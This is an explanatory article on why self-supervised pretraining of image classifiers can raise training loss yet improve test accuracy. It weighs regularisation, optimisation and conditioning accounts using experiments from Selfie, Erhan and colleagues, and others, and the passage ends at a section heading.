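# Why self-supervised pretraining can raise test accuracy while leaving training loss higher

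## What is being compared, and what each explanation predicts

Self-supervised pretraining means training a neural network on unlabelled data, with a task made from the data itself, before training it on labelled examples. Older papers call this "unsupervised pre-training". Trinh, Luong and Le (2019) found in *Selfie* that their pretrained image classifiers usually ended with a higher loss on the labelled training images than networks started from random weights, but classified new images better. The usual explanation is that pretraining acts as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting. A rival explanation is that it makes the network easier to optimise, and some experiments do find that pretrained networks fit the training set more closely.

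### The two runs

The basic experiment compares two training runs. In the run from scratch, a network starts with small random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them to lower the loss on a set of labelled images. In the pretrained run, a network of the same design also starts with random weights but trains on unlabelled images before training on the same labelled set. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), which set the terms of this debate, stresses that the labelled stage has the same objective and procedure in both runs, so only its starting point differs.

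One common pretraining task is patch-filling, in which the network has to restore hidden parts of an image. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into a grid of square patches and remove a random 75% of them. An encoder processes only the remaining patches. A small decoder then takes the encoder's output, plus placeholders for the missing patches, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixels, computed only over the hidden patches. They hide most of the image because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so with few gaps the network could fill them by extending nearby lines and textures. After pretraining, the researchers keep the encoder and discard the decoder. Trinh and colleagues don't have their network predict pixels, but instead train it to pick the patch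 that belongs in a gap from among distractors cut from the same image.

Contrastive pretraining asks the network to recognise two altered copies of one image as a pair. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of $N$ images and make two copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The network turns every copy into a vector $z$. For a pair $i$ and $j$ that came from the same image, the loss is

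$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ copies in the batch. The loss falls when partners point the same way and the copies of other images point elsewhere. Colour distortion is there to block a shortcut, since crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution and the network could match them on that alone. Here too the researchers discard the last few layers and keep the encoder.

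Studies use pretrained weights in one of two ways. Fine-tuning continues to train all of them on the labelled examples. With a frozen representation, the pretrained weights stay fixed, and only a small classifier on top, often a linear one, learns from the labels. A linear classifier has few weights to adjust and may be unable to fit the training labels, so a high training loss there needs no special explanation. The puzzle is why a fine-tuned network sometimes fits the training set less closely than a network trained from scratch, since all its weights can change and it could in principle fit the set just as well.

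Results from one set-up are a poor guide to results from the other. When He and colleagues deepened their decoder from one block to eight, the accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen weights rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, found that on synthetic images the method with the best frozen results saved fewer labels after fine-tuning than a much simpler method that trains the network to tell how far an image has been rotated. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, prove a limit on overfitting for frozen representations, but their proof expressly excludes fine-tuning.

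Even with full fine-tuning, the runs being compared usually differ in more than pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tune one of their large models for 50 passes over the data and train its from-scratch counterpart for 200. This is a fair way to show that pretraining helps, but it would be a bad way to compare training losses, because the pretrained model has less time to fit the labels. Newell and Deng give both runs equal time on the labels. Erhan and colleagues choose the learning rate and the strength of the weight penalty separately for networks with and without pretraining, so these settings may differ between the two labelled stages. The pretrained run also often has more images to learn from. Trinh and colleagues, for example, pretrain on all 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet training set, then use labels for as few as 5% of them. Self-pretraining removes this difference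 by pretraining on exactly the examples that are later used with labels.

### Loss, error and the gap between them

Training loss is the average penalty on the labelled training examples. The penalty is usually cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training error is the share of training images that the network misclassifies, and test error is the same share for images it did not train on. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, or equivalently test error minus training error, which gives

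$$\text{test error} = \text{training error} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

Pretraining can raise training error and still lower test error if the gap between the two shrinks by more than training error rises. In an invented example, a network trained from scratch misclassifies 1% of its training images and 25% of the test images, a gap of 24 points. A pretrained network misclassifies 4% of the training images and 21% of the test images, a gap of 17 points. Training error rises by 3 points and the gap shrinks by 7, so test error falls by 4.

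The equation is true by definition, which limits its use. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) point out in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* that modern networks often reach a training error close to zero, which reduces the equation to "test error = 0 + test error". If both runs classify every training image correctly, any difference in their test error is also the difference in their gaps, whatever caused it. A smaller gap is then no evidence that pretraining works by reducing overfitting.

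Loss can also change without a change in error. In a problem with two classes, suppose one network gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. Both classify the image correctly, but their losses on it are $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ and $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. If every training image had these probabilities, both networks would have a training accuracy of 100% and very different training losses. Multiplying the less confident network's output scores by about 5.4 would turn each 0.6 into 0.9 without changing any decision. Long training has a similar effect in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues note that training to convergence makes the weights grow and concentrates the predicted probabilities on one class. A higher training loss after pretraining may therefore reflect more mistakes on the training set or only less confidence in the same correct answers,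 and we can't tell which from the loss curve alone.

### Three accounts of the benefit

Regularisation is any change to training meant to lower test error rather than training error, typically by making it harder for the network to fit chance patterns in the training set. Weight decay, a standard example, adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Larger weights then lower the total loss only if they improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, which keeps the weights near their starting values. Erhan and colleagues observe that the number of steps times the learning rate behaves like the inverse of a penalty strength, so fewer or smaller steps constrain the weights more tightly. Both methods tend to leave training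 loss higher than it would otherwise be. Early stopping also makes training loss harder to interpret, because the network might have fitted the training set better if training had continued.

On the regularisation account, pretraining steers the network away from solutions that fit the training set but generalise badly, without using a penalty term. The loss surface of a deep network has many basins of attraction, each a region of starting weights from which gradient descent reaches the same solution. On this account, pretraining puts the network in a basin shaped by the structure of the images, and the network stays there during later training.

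The optimisation account holds that gradient descent from random weights gets stuck or progresses slowly, and that pretraining helps it find solutions it would otherwise miss or take longer to reach. Newell and Deng argue that this could matter even when labels are plentiful, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to fit a large labelled set well, and a better start could help as residual links (shortcuts around layers) do. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) report such a case, in which self-pretraining raises the training accuracy of transformers on long sequences.

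These two accounts can both be true, as Erhan and colleagues acknowledge. The same starting point might speed up training and also restrict where it ends. Nakkiran and colleagues fine-tuned an image model from an early and from a final pretraining checkpoint. The fully pretrained version generalised better from 2,000 labelled images, and it also learned faster when training approximated an endless supply of new images.

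The conditioning account holds that pretraining helps only by giving individual weights a better range or distribution, in which case nothing the network learned about images matters. Erhan and colleagues tested this by recording a histogram of the pretrained weights in each layer, drawing new weights independently from those histograms, and fine-tuning from there. This roughly preserves each layer's distribution of weights but removes the coordination between them. On handwritten digits, networks with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.77% from ordinary random weights, 1.69% from weights drawn from the histograms, and 1.37% from real pretraining. With one hidden layer, the histogram weights did slightly worse than ordinary random weights (1.94% against 1.81%). These were small networks of an old type, but *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a study of language models pretrained on abstract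 data, considered a similar explanation and traced the benefit to the precise structure of the weights rather than their magnitude.

### The predictions, and how firm they are

The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause. "Benefit" means the gain in test accuracy over training from scratch.

| What the experiment looks at | Regularisation account | Optimisation account | Conditioning account |
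|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss after equally long supervised training | Higher, or no lower | Lower, or equally low but sooner | As for optimisation; random weights with the same distribution should do just as well |
| More labels | Benefit shrinks as overfitting becomes less of a problem | Benefit persists | Benefit persists |
| Larger models | Benefit grows; pretraining may hurt small models | Benefit grows if larger models are harder to train | No firm prediction |
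| Added regularisers | Benefit shrinks, because they do part of the same job | Benefit remains | Benefit remains |
| Wrong labels in the training set | Network fits them less readily | Network fits them as readily, or more so | As for optimisation |

The predictions in the training loss row are the firmest. Erhan and colleagues treat the optimisation and regularisation accounts as predicting opposite results here, and a higher loss after long training does count against a pure optimisation account. It is less clear that regularisation requires a higher loss, because where many solutions fit the training set equally well, pretraining could pick one that generalises without changing the training loss. Comparing test loss at equal training loss is more informative. If the pretrained network has lower test loss there, its advantage cannot come only from reaching a lower training loss.

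The effect of adding labels does not clearly separate the two explanations. Newell and Deng follow the textbook reasoning that a benefit which fades as labels accumulate points to regularisation, and one which lasts points to optimisation. Erhan and colleagues agree that ordinary regularisers fade, and in their own experiment with a practically unlimited supply of digits, the best amount of weight decay was zero. But they expect pretraining to be an exception. If the early steps of training fix the basin, no number of later examples can change it, and pretraining could even lower the training loss once the training set is very large. A lasting benefit is therefore compatible with this version of the regularisation account. A fading benefit is also compatible with the optimisation account, because at a fixed number of passes over the data, more labelled images mean more gradient steps, which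 may let a slow run from scratch catch up.

A benefit that grows with model size does little to distinguish the two explanations, because larger models can overfit more and can also be harder to train. Harm to small models distinguishes them better, because an extra constraint could hurt a network with little spare capacity, whereas a pure aid to optimisation should not.

Added regularisers are hard to compare with pretraining because they work differently. Weight decay shrinks weights regardless of what the images contain, while pretraining favours weights that capture how images vary. If pretraining still helps when weight decay is used, the benefit might come from better optimisation or from a form of regularisation that weight decay cannot provide.

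The prediction about wrong labels depends on how long training lasts and which weights can change. A large network can eventually fit random labels, so the regularisation account is better read as a claim about how soon or how easily that happens, though it doesn't specify the length of the delay. Bansal and colleagues measure memorisation by randomising a small fraction of the training labels, then comparing accuracy on the whole training set with accuracy on the mislabelled images, both scored against the original labels. A large difference means that the network has fitted the wrong labels. When the representation is frozen, a small classifier lacks the capacity to memorise many wrong labels, so a small difference doesn't show how a fully fine-tuned network would behave.

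## Loss curves: worse fit to the training set, better test accuracy

The modern form of the puzzle is based on a single sentence in *Selfie*, where Trinh and colleagues write that their pretrained models "usually converge to a higher training loss". They take this, together with the better test accuracy, as a sign of strong regularisation. They plot one example, and how strong that evidence is depends on how they set up the two runs.

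### The Selfie experiment

For pretraining, Trinh and colleagues cut each photograph, 224 pixels square, into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. They feed half or three-quarters of the patches to an encoder and hold back the rest. A convolutional network turns every patch into a vector separately, so during pretraining it never processes a picture as a whole. A small transformer then pools the vectors of the visible patches into one vector $u$. To ask which patch belongs in a particular gap, the researchers add a vector $e$ that encodes the position of the gap. If $h_1,\dots,h_m$ are the vectors of the held-back patches and $h_c$ is the right one, the loss is

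$$-\log \frac{\exp\big((u+e)\cdot h_c\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big((u+e)\cdot h_j\big)}.$$

This loss has much the same form as the contrastive loss, but uses patches instead of altered copies. The wrong answers come from the same photograph, which makes them harder to rule out. Late in pretraining, most remaining mistakes are swaps between similar patches, such as two pieces of sky.

The network that processes the patches uses the first three of ResNet-50's four convolutional blocks. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights. Pretraining all four blocks gave similar results, so Trinh and colleagues left out the last one to save computation. For fine-tuning, they run the whole ResNet-50 on complete images. The first three blocks start with their pretrained weights, the fourth starts with random weights, and all four train on the labels. The network trained from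 scratch starts with random weights in every block.

The plotted example uses labels for 10% of ImageNet, about 120,000 images, and shows training loss, test loss and test accuracy over 120,000 steps. At 1,024 images per step, each network passes over the labelled images about a thousand times. The pretrained network finishes with the higher training loss but classifies new images better. With this subset of labels, test accuracy averaged 61.9% after pretraining and 59.6% from scratch.

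After a thousand passes through the training set, the pretrained network's higher training loss is unlikely to be the result of too little training. Still, either network may not have reached a minimum. The learning rate follows a cosine curve down, normally to about zero, so both losses would level off near the end of the schedule even if a longer schedule could have lowered them further.

The accuracy gain is also better documented than the loss difference. Trinh and colleagues trained each network from five random seeds. On this subset, test accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and its standard deviation was only 0.2 points. They give no numerical values for training loss, plot only the one example, and don't say how many of their settings they mean by "usually".

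### Test loss at equal training loss

Erhan and colleagues had published a much fuller set of loss curves nine years earlier, for much smaller networks. Their main dataset was MNIST, which contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They used networks with one to five hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output) and 400, 800 or 1,200 units in each. They pretrained on the same digits they used in the labelled stage, so their pretraining added no extra images, unlike Selfie's.

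Pretraining proceeded one layer at a time, using denoising autoencoders for the main loss curves. The first layer receives an image with some pixels set to zero and learns to restore the original. The second layer then does the same with the first layer's output while the first layer stays fixed, and so on for each layer above. Other experiments used restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution over a layer's inputs. Each layer was pretrained for 50 passes over the digits, and the labelled stage took another 50.

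Small networks take little compute to train, so the researchers could repeat each run many times. For each depth, with and without pretraining, they tried a grid of settings on ten random seeds and kept the settings with the lowest validation error. They then trained networks with those settings from up to 400 new seeds.

Erhan and colleagues plotted test loss against training loss, both on logarithmic scales. Each run gives one curve, with a point after every pass over the data. Training loss falls during a run, so the curve moves from right to left. While it also moves downwards, the network is getting better on new digits. Where it turns upwards, test loss is rising while training loss still falls, which is a form of overfitting. Any vertical line through the plot crosses the curves at points where the networks fit the training digits equally well, even if they needed different numbers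 of passes to get there.

At the same training loss, the pretrained networks consistently had lower test loss, so a closer fit to the training set cannot fully explain the improvement. Unlike a comparison of final losses, this result doesn't depend on when training stopped.

The final losses are less consistent. With one hidden layer, pretrained networks reached a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, as expected under the optimisation account. (One figure caption describes the pretrained loss as higher, but the text twice describes it as lower.) For two or three hidden layers, the paper says only that a lower loss was "not necessarily the case" in its results section, but says in its discussion that training error was worse with pretraining. According to the captions of related plots of two-layer networks, training also ran longer without pretraining. If that is true of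 the loss curves too, the networks trained from scratch had more time to lower their training loss.

Erhan and colleagues tentatively explain why depth matters. Each pretrained layer captures some information about the class of a digit, but the next layer may not pass all of it on. Fine-tuning should recover what is missing, though this may be harder in a deeper network. They suspect that restricted Boltzmann machines in particular lose such information, although the curves they want to explain came from denoising autoencoders.

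If they are right, the case for regularisation is weaker. A deep pretrained network would fit the training set less well partly because information it needs is hard to recover, which is a handicap rather than a useful constraint. The higher training loss and better test accuracy could then be separate effects of pretraining.

Erhan and colleagues also varied how many layers they pretrained. In networks with three hidden layers, they used restricted Boltzmann machines to pretrain none of the layers, the bottom one, the bottom two, or all three. The remaining layers started with random weights, much as the last block does in Selfie. After the same number of passes over MNIST, networks with more pretrained layers had a higher final training loss and generalised better. This graded effect is harder to dismiss as an accident of one setting, and Erhan and colleagues count it as further support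 for regularisation. It would also fit their idea about lost information, because information can be lost at each pretrained layer.

### The dispute over a 20-unit layer

Training loss is a poor measure of how well gradient descent has trained the lower layers of a deep network. If the top two layers are wide enough, they can fit the training set almost regardless of what the layers below compute. Two networks might therefore have the same low training loss even though one has useful lower layers and the other's have learned very little.

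In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2007) limited the top hidden layer to 20 units so that the network would have to rely on its lower layers to fit the training set. Pretrained networks had lower training and test error than networks without pretraining, which suggests that pretraining helps gradient descent train the lower layers.

The 2010 study, of which Yoshua Bengio was also an author, disputes this conclusion. Erhan and colleagues object that the earlier experiment used early stopping, which is itself a regulariser. They suggest that the networks without pretraining had not moved far towards their minimum when early stopping ended their training.

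Suppose a network trained from scratch starts to do worse on held-out images when its training error is still 3%, while a pretrained network keeps improving on them until its training error is 1%. Early stopping halts each network at that point, so the pretrained one finishes with the lower training error. If training had continued, the network trained from scratch might have reached 0% and the pretrained one 0.5%. Here, the lower training error at the stopping point is a result of better generalisation, not its cause.

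Erhan and colleagues repeated the 20-unit test on MNIST without early stopping. This time the pretrained networks finished with a higher training loss than the networks trained from scratch, but a lower test loss. This result counts against the idea that pretraining leads gradient descent to deeper minima of the training loss, at least on these digits. The 2007 measurements could still be right, because the two experiments measured the networks at different stages of training. A pretrained network may fit the training set faster at first and less closely in the end.

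In the shorter conference version of their paper, Erhan and colleagues conclude that pretraining plays "predominantly a regularization role", though the picture is more nuanced when the supply of digits is practically unlimited. In a 2012 review, *Representation Learning*, Bengio and two coauthors from that paper describe the regularisation effect as clear from these experiments. They call the optimisation effect "more difficult to tease out", because the top two layers can overfit whether or not the lower layers compute anything useful. They also note several signs that lower layers are hard to train from labels. Their account therefore allows for an optimisation benefit that training loss does not reveal.

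### What else can move the training loss

A higher training loss with better test accuracy does not prove that pretraining acted as a regulariser, because ordinary differences between two training runs can also change the training loss.

One such difference is the learning rate. Trinh and colleagues tune its maximum for each experiment, choosing among six values from 0.01 to 0.4 by performance on held-out images. The rates for the pretrained run and the run from scratch could therefore differ by up to 40-fold. A pretrained network may do best with small steps, which preserve more of what it has learned but can also leave training loss higher. In that case, the difference in loss would come at least partly from the step size. The gain in accuracy would still need another explanation, because the network trained from scratch was tuned over the same six rates and did worse even with its best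 one.

Erhan and colleagues also searched over the number of units per layer, so their two sets of curves may come from networks of different widths. A wider network can usually fit a training set more closely. Comparing test loss at equal training loss removes the effect of when training stopped, but not the difference in width.

Unequal convergence can distort a comparison badly. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) gives an example from outside image classification, using frozen networks that process graphs. When the researchers trained a linear classifier for 100 steps on each network's output, pretraining appeared to add 9.5 points of accuracy on one dataset. With a regularised classifier instead, the gain was 1.5 points. The pretrained network's accuracy barely changed (from 91.8% to 92.2%), but the untrained network's rose from 82.3% to 90.7%. The untrained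 network's output values were much smaller, which slowed the classifier's learning. Rescaling them before the same 100 steps cut the gain from pretraining to 2.3 points.

In that case, the network that had not been pretrained was trained for too few steps. The same problem in Selfie should raise the training loss of the network trained from scratch, but Trinh and colleagues saw higher training loss in the pretrained network. Slow convergence could explain their result only if the pretrained network converged more slowly towards the end of training.

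Data augmentation, which randomly changes training images by, for example, cropping or flipping them, also affects the loss. Training programs commonly record the loss on these altered images, which are harder to classify than the originals. Stronger augmentation therefore raises the recorded loss and often improves test accuracy, the same pattern Trinh and colleagues observed after pretraining. A fair comparison needs the same augmentation for training from scratch and for fine-tuning. In *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models*, Li, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply one set of alterations to the classifiers trained from scratch and to all the pretrained ones during fine-tuning. Even then, a network pretrained to treat crops of one image alike may classify altered images more easily, which would lower its recorded loss.

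Weight decay can affect the comparison if its strength differs between the runs. Trinh and colleagues avoid this by using a strength of 0.0001 throughout, whereas Erhan and colleagues let their grid search choose among four strengths, including zero. Some programs also add the weight decay penalty to the loss they record. Erhan and colleagues note that pretraining makes weights larger, so a pretrained network could then have a higher recorded loss than one trained without pretraining, even if the two make identical predictions.

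Finally, the difference in training loss may be only a difference in confidence. Erhan and colleagues often write of "training error", but their loss plots show the logarithm of the cross-entropy, and a logarithmic scale magnifies differences between very small losses. If two networks give the correct digit a probability of 99.9% and 99.99% on every training image, their training losses are about 0.001 and 0.0001, and neither makes a mistake. On the plot they would be as far apart as networks with losses of 1 and 0.1, which probably would differ in how many digits they get wrong.

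The pretrained MNIST networks had lower test error as well as lower test loss, so the benefit of pretraining is not just a difference in confidence. But confidence could explain some or all of the difference in training loss, which is the part of the evidence that is supposed to identify regularisation as the cause.

### A comparison that would control for these differences

To separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of training settings, an experiment would need to keep the labelled stage identical and measure more than one kind of fit. It could proceed as follows:

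1. Pretrain one network only on the images that will later have labels. Give the other network the same design, and use the same random starting weights for any layers that pretraining leaves out.
2. Train both on the labels at every combination of learning rate and weight decay in a grid, with the same augmentation and batch size. Publish the losses for the whole grid, since the best setting for one network may not be the best for the other.
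3. Repeat the runs with schedules two and four times as long, from several random seeds, to check whether the difference in training loss persists.
4. After each pass, pause training and measure cross-entropy on the unaltered training images, without the weight penalty. Count the training mistakes as well.
5. Multiply each network's output scores by the factor that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of held-out images, then calculate training loss again. This reduces differences that come only from confidence.
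6. Compare test loss and test error at equal training loss.

If the pretrained network still had a higher training loss and made more training mistakes in most settings, tuning and confidence would no longer be plausible explanations. If the difference disappeared when both networks used the same learning rate, the gap in the original loss curves would have been due more to learning rate than to pretraining. If the difference shrank steadily with longer schedules, that would suggest slow convergence.

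This design would still not distinguish a useful constraint from the loss of information that Erhan and colleagues describe. It might help to freeze the pretrained layers and train new upper layers on top of them. If the new layers could fit the training labels easily, the pretrained layers must have preserved the information needed to do so.

Some studies train the two networks for different lengths of time, as He and colleagues did. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a study of cell images, trained its randomly initialised networks for longer. A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) still reached only 87.8% accuracy from random weights, compared with 90.5% after pretraining. Training losses from such runs would be comparable only if both had stopped falling.

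### Loss curves from 2025 and 2026

Most recent image studies with loss curves do not show the Selfie pattern. Several report that pretrained networks fit the training data more easily than networks trained from scratch, but their tasks and comparisons differ from Selfie's.

Like Selfie, *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) uses many unlabelled images and few labelled ones. It classifies galaxies by shape, starting from either self-supervised or random weights. With pretrained weights, training loss fell smoothly and validation accuracy rose steadily. With random weights, training loss fluctuated widely and validation accuracy stalled near 40%. This looks like a failure of optimisation rather than overfitting, since the network trained from scratch never fit the training set well. Too high a learning rate can cause the same fluctuations, so it would be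 useful to know whether training from random weights also failed at lower rates.

*NeuroSeg Meets DINOv3* (2026) found that using weights from DINOv3, Meta's large self-supervised image model, led to lower training loss, faster convergence and smoother training, with the greatest advantage early in training. The network was trained to trace neurons in three-dimensional scans, which requires labeling individual points rather than whole images. Coser and colleagues also found a closer fit to the training data after pretraining, in transformers that classify images as long sequences of pixels.

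*Mitigating Overfitting in Medical Imaging* (2025), a study of skin lesions, comes closer to the Selfie pattern, but it compares two kinds of pretraining. The network that started from ImageNet weights learned quickly and reached 87% accuracy on the training images, but only 75% on validation images. The network with self-supervised pretraining learned more slowly and finished with a training loss of 0.115 and a validation loss of 0.110, which show no sign of overfitting. However, its loss was falling faster in the later passes than in the first 30, so it may not have finished fitting the training set. The study also cannot show whether self-supervised pretraining raised the training loss, because it has no network trained from random weights for comparison.

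*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) compares contrastive pretraining with a random start over 100 passes of fine-tuning, but it uses training sets in which some labels are wrong. The classifiers trained from scratch overfitted faster than the pretrained ones. The paper describes training loss as rising during overfitting, and rising more in the networks trained from scratch. Loss on the labels a network is learning normally falls at that stage, so these curves are hard to compare with Selfie's.

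Li and colleagues control the data more carefully than Trinh and colleagues did. They use the same images for pretraining and labelled training, and repeat each experiment with three random subsets. Several pretraining methods improved test accuracy on small samples of natural images. But the main results are test scores, which cannot show how closely each network fitted its training set. They also keep the version of each classifier that does best on validation data, so comparing training losses at that point would have the same early-stopping problem. Their explanation of the benefit does not require a higher training loss. They argue that when labels are scarce, many representations fit them equally well, and the labels alone provide little information about which will generalise.

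## Theory: how a starting point can limit overfitting

A fully fine-tuned network can still compute every function it could have learned from scratch. Most regularisers restrict the weights or add a penalty to the loss, but pretraining does neither during the labelled stage. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) points out that good optimisation should lead to the same solution from any start, except where several minima have the same training loss. If pretraining limits overfitting, it must do so by changing where gradient descent starts, which affects the solution it approaches and how close it gets before training stops.

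### A prior over basins

Erhan and colleagues describe the effect of the starting point as a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights that holds before any labels come in. They divide the space of possible weights $\theta$ into basins of attraction $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and write $v_k$ for the volume of basin $R_k$. If $\pi_k$ is the probability that pretraining ends in that basin, the prior is

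$$P(\theta) = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[\theta \in R_k]\,\frac{\pi_k}{v_k}.$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\theta \in R_k]$ equals 1 inside the basin $R_k$ and 0 outside it, so only one term of the sum counts for any given $\theta$. Dividing by the volume spreads each basin's probability evenly over it. The formula is the same for a network trained from scratch, except that $\pi_k$ is the probability that random starting weights fall in the basin. The quantity $-\log P(\theta)$ then acts as a penalty.

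Suppose there are two basins, each with a volume of 1, and random weights fall in each half the time. The penalty is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ in both, so it favors neither. If pretraining ends in the first basin 99% of the time, the penalty is about 0.01 there and about 4.6 in the second.

Unlike weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, this penalty is constant within each basin, so it doesn't affect the updates there. It acts only through the choice of starting point. The minimum of the favoured basin could be higher or lower than those of other basins, so the formula doesn't determine whether pretraining raises or lowers training loss.

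Erhan and colleagues call the formula "just an illustration", because nobody has an expression for the probabilities or the volumes. The basins also depend on the labelled training set, although less as that set grows. The argument holds only if the weights stay in the basin where they start.

Pretraining may keep the weights in one basin of the loss surface because it makes them larger. In a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, larger weights make the network more nonlinear. The loss surface around them has more peaks and plateaus, which makes it harder for gradient descent to travel far. Many newer networks use other kinds of unit, so this explanation may not apply to them even if their weights stay in one basin.

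### Do the runs end in different basins?

Erhan and colleagues compared networks by their outputs rather than their weights, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights without changing what the network computes. After each stage of training on handwritten digits, they joined a network's outputs on all the test images into one vector. They did this for 50 pretrained networks and 50 trained from scratch, then plotted the vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, which mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, and Isomap, which mainly preserves the overall layout.

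The networks with and without pretraining started in different regions and stayed there. Within each group, the networks moved together for about seven passes over the data and then separated, which suggests that each network was approaching its own minimum. In the Isomap plot, the pretrained networks occupied a much smaller area and grew more alike during training, while the others grew less alike.

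These plots fit the idea of separate basins but don't prove it, because two networks could give different outputs and still lie in the same wide basin of the loss surface. A more direct test is to move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and check whether the loss rises. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used this test, among others, in *The Butterfly Effect* and found that extremely small changes early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different minima. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. This evidence, which doesn't rely on sigmoid units or two-dimensional plots, supports the claim that early training largely determines where a run ends.

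If pretraining replaces this early phase, later training should change the weights relatively little. Erhan and colleagues compared the patterns that units respond to before and after 7.5 million updates on labelled data. The first-layer patterns looked almost the same, and the third-layer patterns changed more. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also note that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to stay in one basin and make similar predictions.

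A prior concentrated on a few basins should also make the result depend less on the random seed. Erhan and colleagues trained networks from 400 seeds at each depth. With pretraining, test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, and its spread across seeds stayed about the same. Without pretraining, test error rose beyond two layers and the spread grew sharply. These results are consistent with such a prior, but an aid to optimisation could also produce them. The researchers could not train networks with five hidden layers at all without pretraining, which looks like a failure to optimise rather than overfitting.

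Another of their tests measured how much different parts of the training data influence the final network. They distorted MNIST images to make a stream of 10 million digits and divided it into ten blocks. For each block, they retrained a one-layer network on ten versions of the stream, each with a different random draw of that block, and measured how much the network's outputs on fixed test images varied.

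Early blocks of training examples influenced the result more than those in the middle. The last blocks also had a large influence, because the learning rate was constant and recent examples therefore counted for more. Pretrained networks varied less overall, and even the first labelled examples after pretraining had less influence than the first examples in a run from scratch. Pretraining thus makes the result depend less on which labelled examples come first, and one would expect a regulariser to reduce variance in this way.

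### A better start without a higher training loss

None of this explains why training loss is higher. In a linear model, we can calculate the effect of the starting point exactly. Let the prediction be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the true weights be $(2,0)$, so that only $x_1$ matters. The training set has one example, $x=(1,1)$ with label $y=2$. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly.

For squared error, the gradient is the prediction error times the input, up to a constant. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount. Gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started:

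- From $(0,0)$, it adds 1 to each weight and ends at $(1,1)$.
- From $(1.5,0)$, it adds 0.25 to each weight and ends at $(1.75,0.25)$.

Both runs reach zero training loss. The run that starts from zero ends at a squared distance of 2 from the true weights, and the other run ends at 0.125. If new inputs have independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, these squared distances are the expected squared errors on new examples.

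The better start also has the lower training loss at every step before convergence. Its first prediction is off by 0.5 rather than 2, and each step shrinks both errors by the same proportion, so its loss stays at one sixteenth of the other's.

Training loss is a poor guide to weight error here, as other starting points show. A run from $(0,1.5)$ has exactly the same loss curve as the run from $(1.5,0)$, but ends at $(0.25,1.75)$ with a squared weight error of 6.125. A run from $(-1,-3)$ has nine times the loss of the run from zero at every step, yet ends exactly at the true weights. The difference in loss disappears with enough training, so a good start alone cannot explain a training loss that stays higher after convergence in this model. In a deep network it could, but only if the start led to a basin with a higher minimum.

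In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse a model in which pretraining also changes the size of each feature. In their diagonal linear network, each input is multiplied by two weights in turn, and the product of these weights is its coefficient. Separate positive and negative pathways let the coefficient have either sign. After pretraining, they reset the second layer of weights and balance the pathways so that the network's output is zero. The pretrained network therefore begins fine-tuning with no advantage in training loss.

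They train the model until it fits every labelled example. They prove that, of all the perfect fits, gradient descent reaches the one with the smallest total penalty, where features that were large after pretraining cost less to use. In one limiting case the penalty is

$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|b_i|},$$

where $b_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ after pretraining and $\beta_i$ is its coefficient after fine-tuning. In the one-example problem, suppose pretraining left $x_1$ with a coefficient nine times that of $x_2$. The smallest penalty then belongs to the weights $(1.8, 0.2)$, with a squared error of 0.08. Training loss still ends at zero.

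Whether pretraining has this effect depends on the initial weights. If they are very large before pretraining, or if the second layer's weights are very large after being reset, the penalty no longer depends on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues also prove a trade-off in which a network that relies most strongly on pretrained features cannot also have the strongest preference for using only a few of them.

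A test of this idea used a ResNet-18 image classifier, pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with 50 random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, although the individual settings did not always rank in that order. The pretraining used labels, so the result is evidence about starting weights in general rather than self-supervised pretraining in particular.

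### Suppressed features and higher training loss

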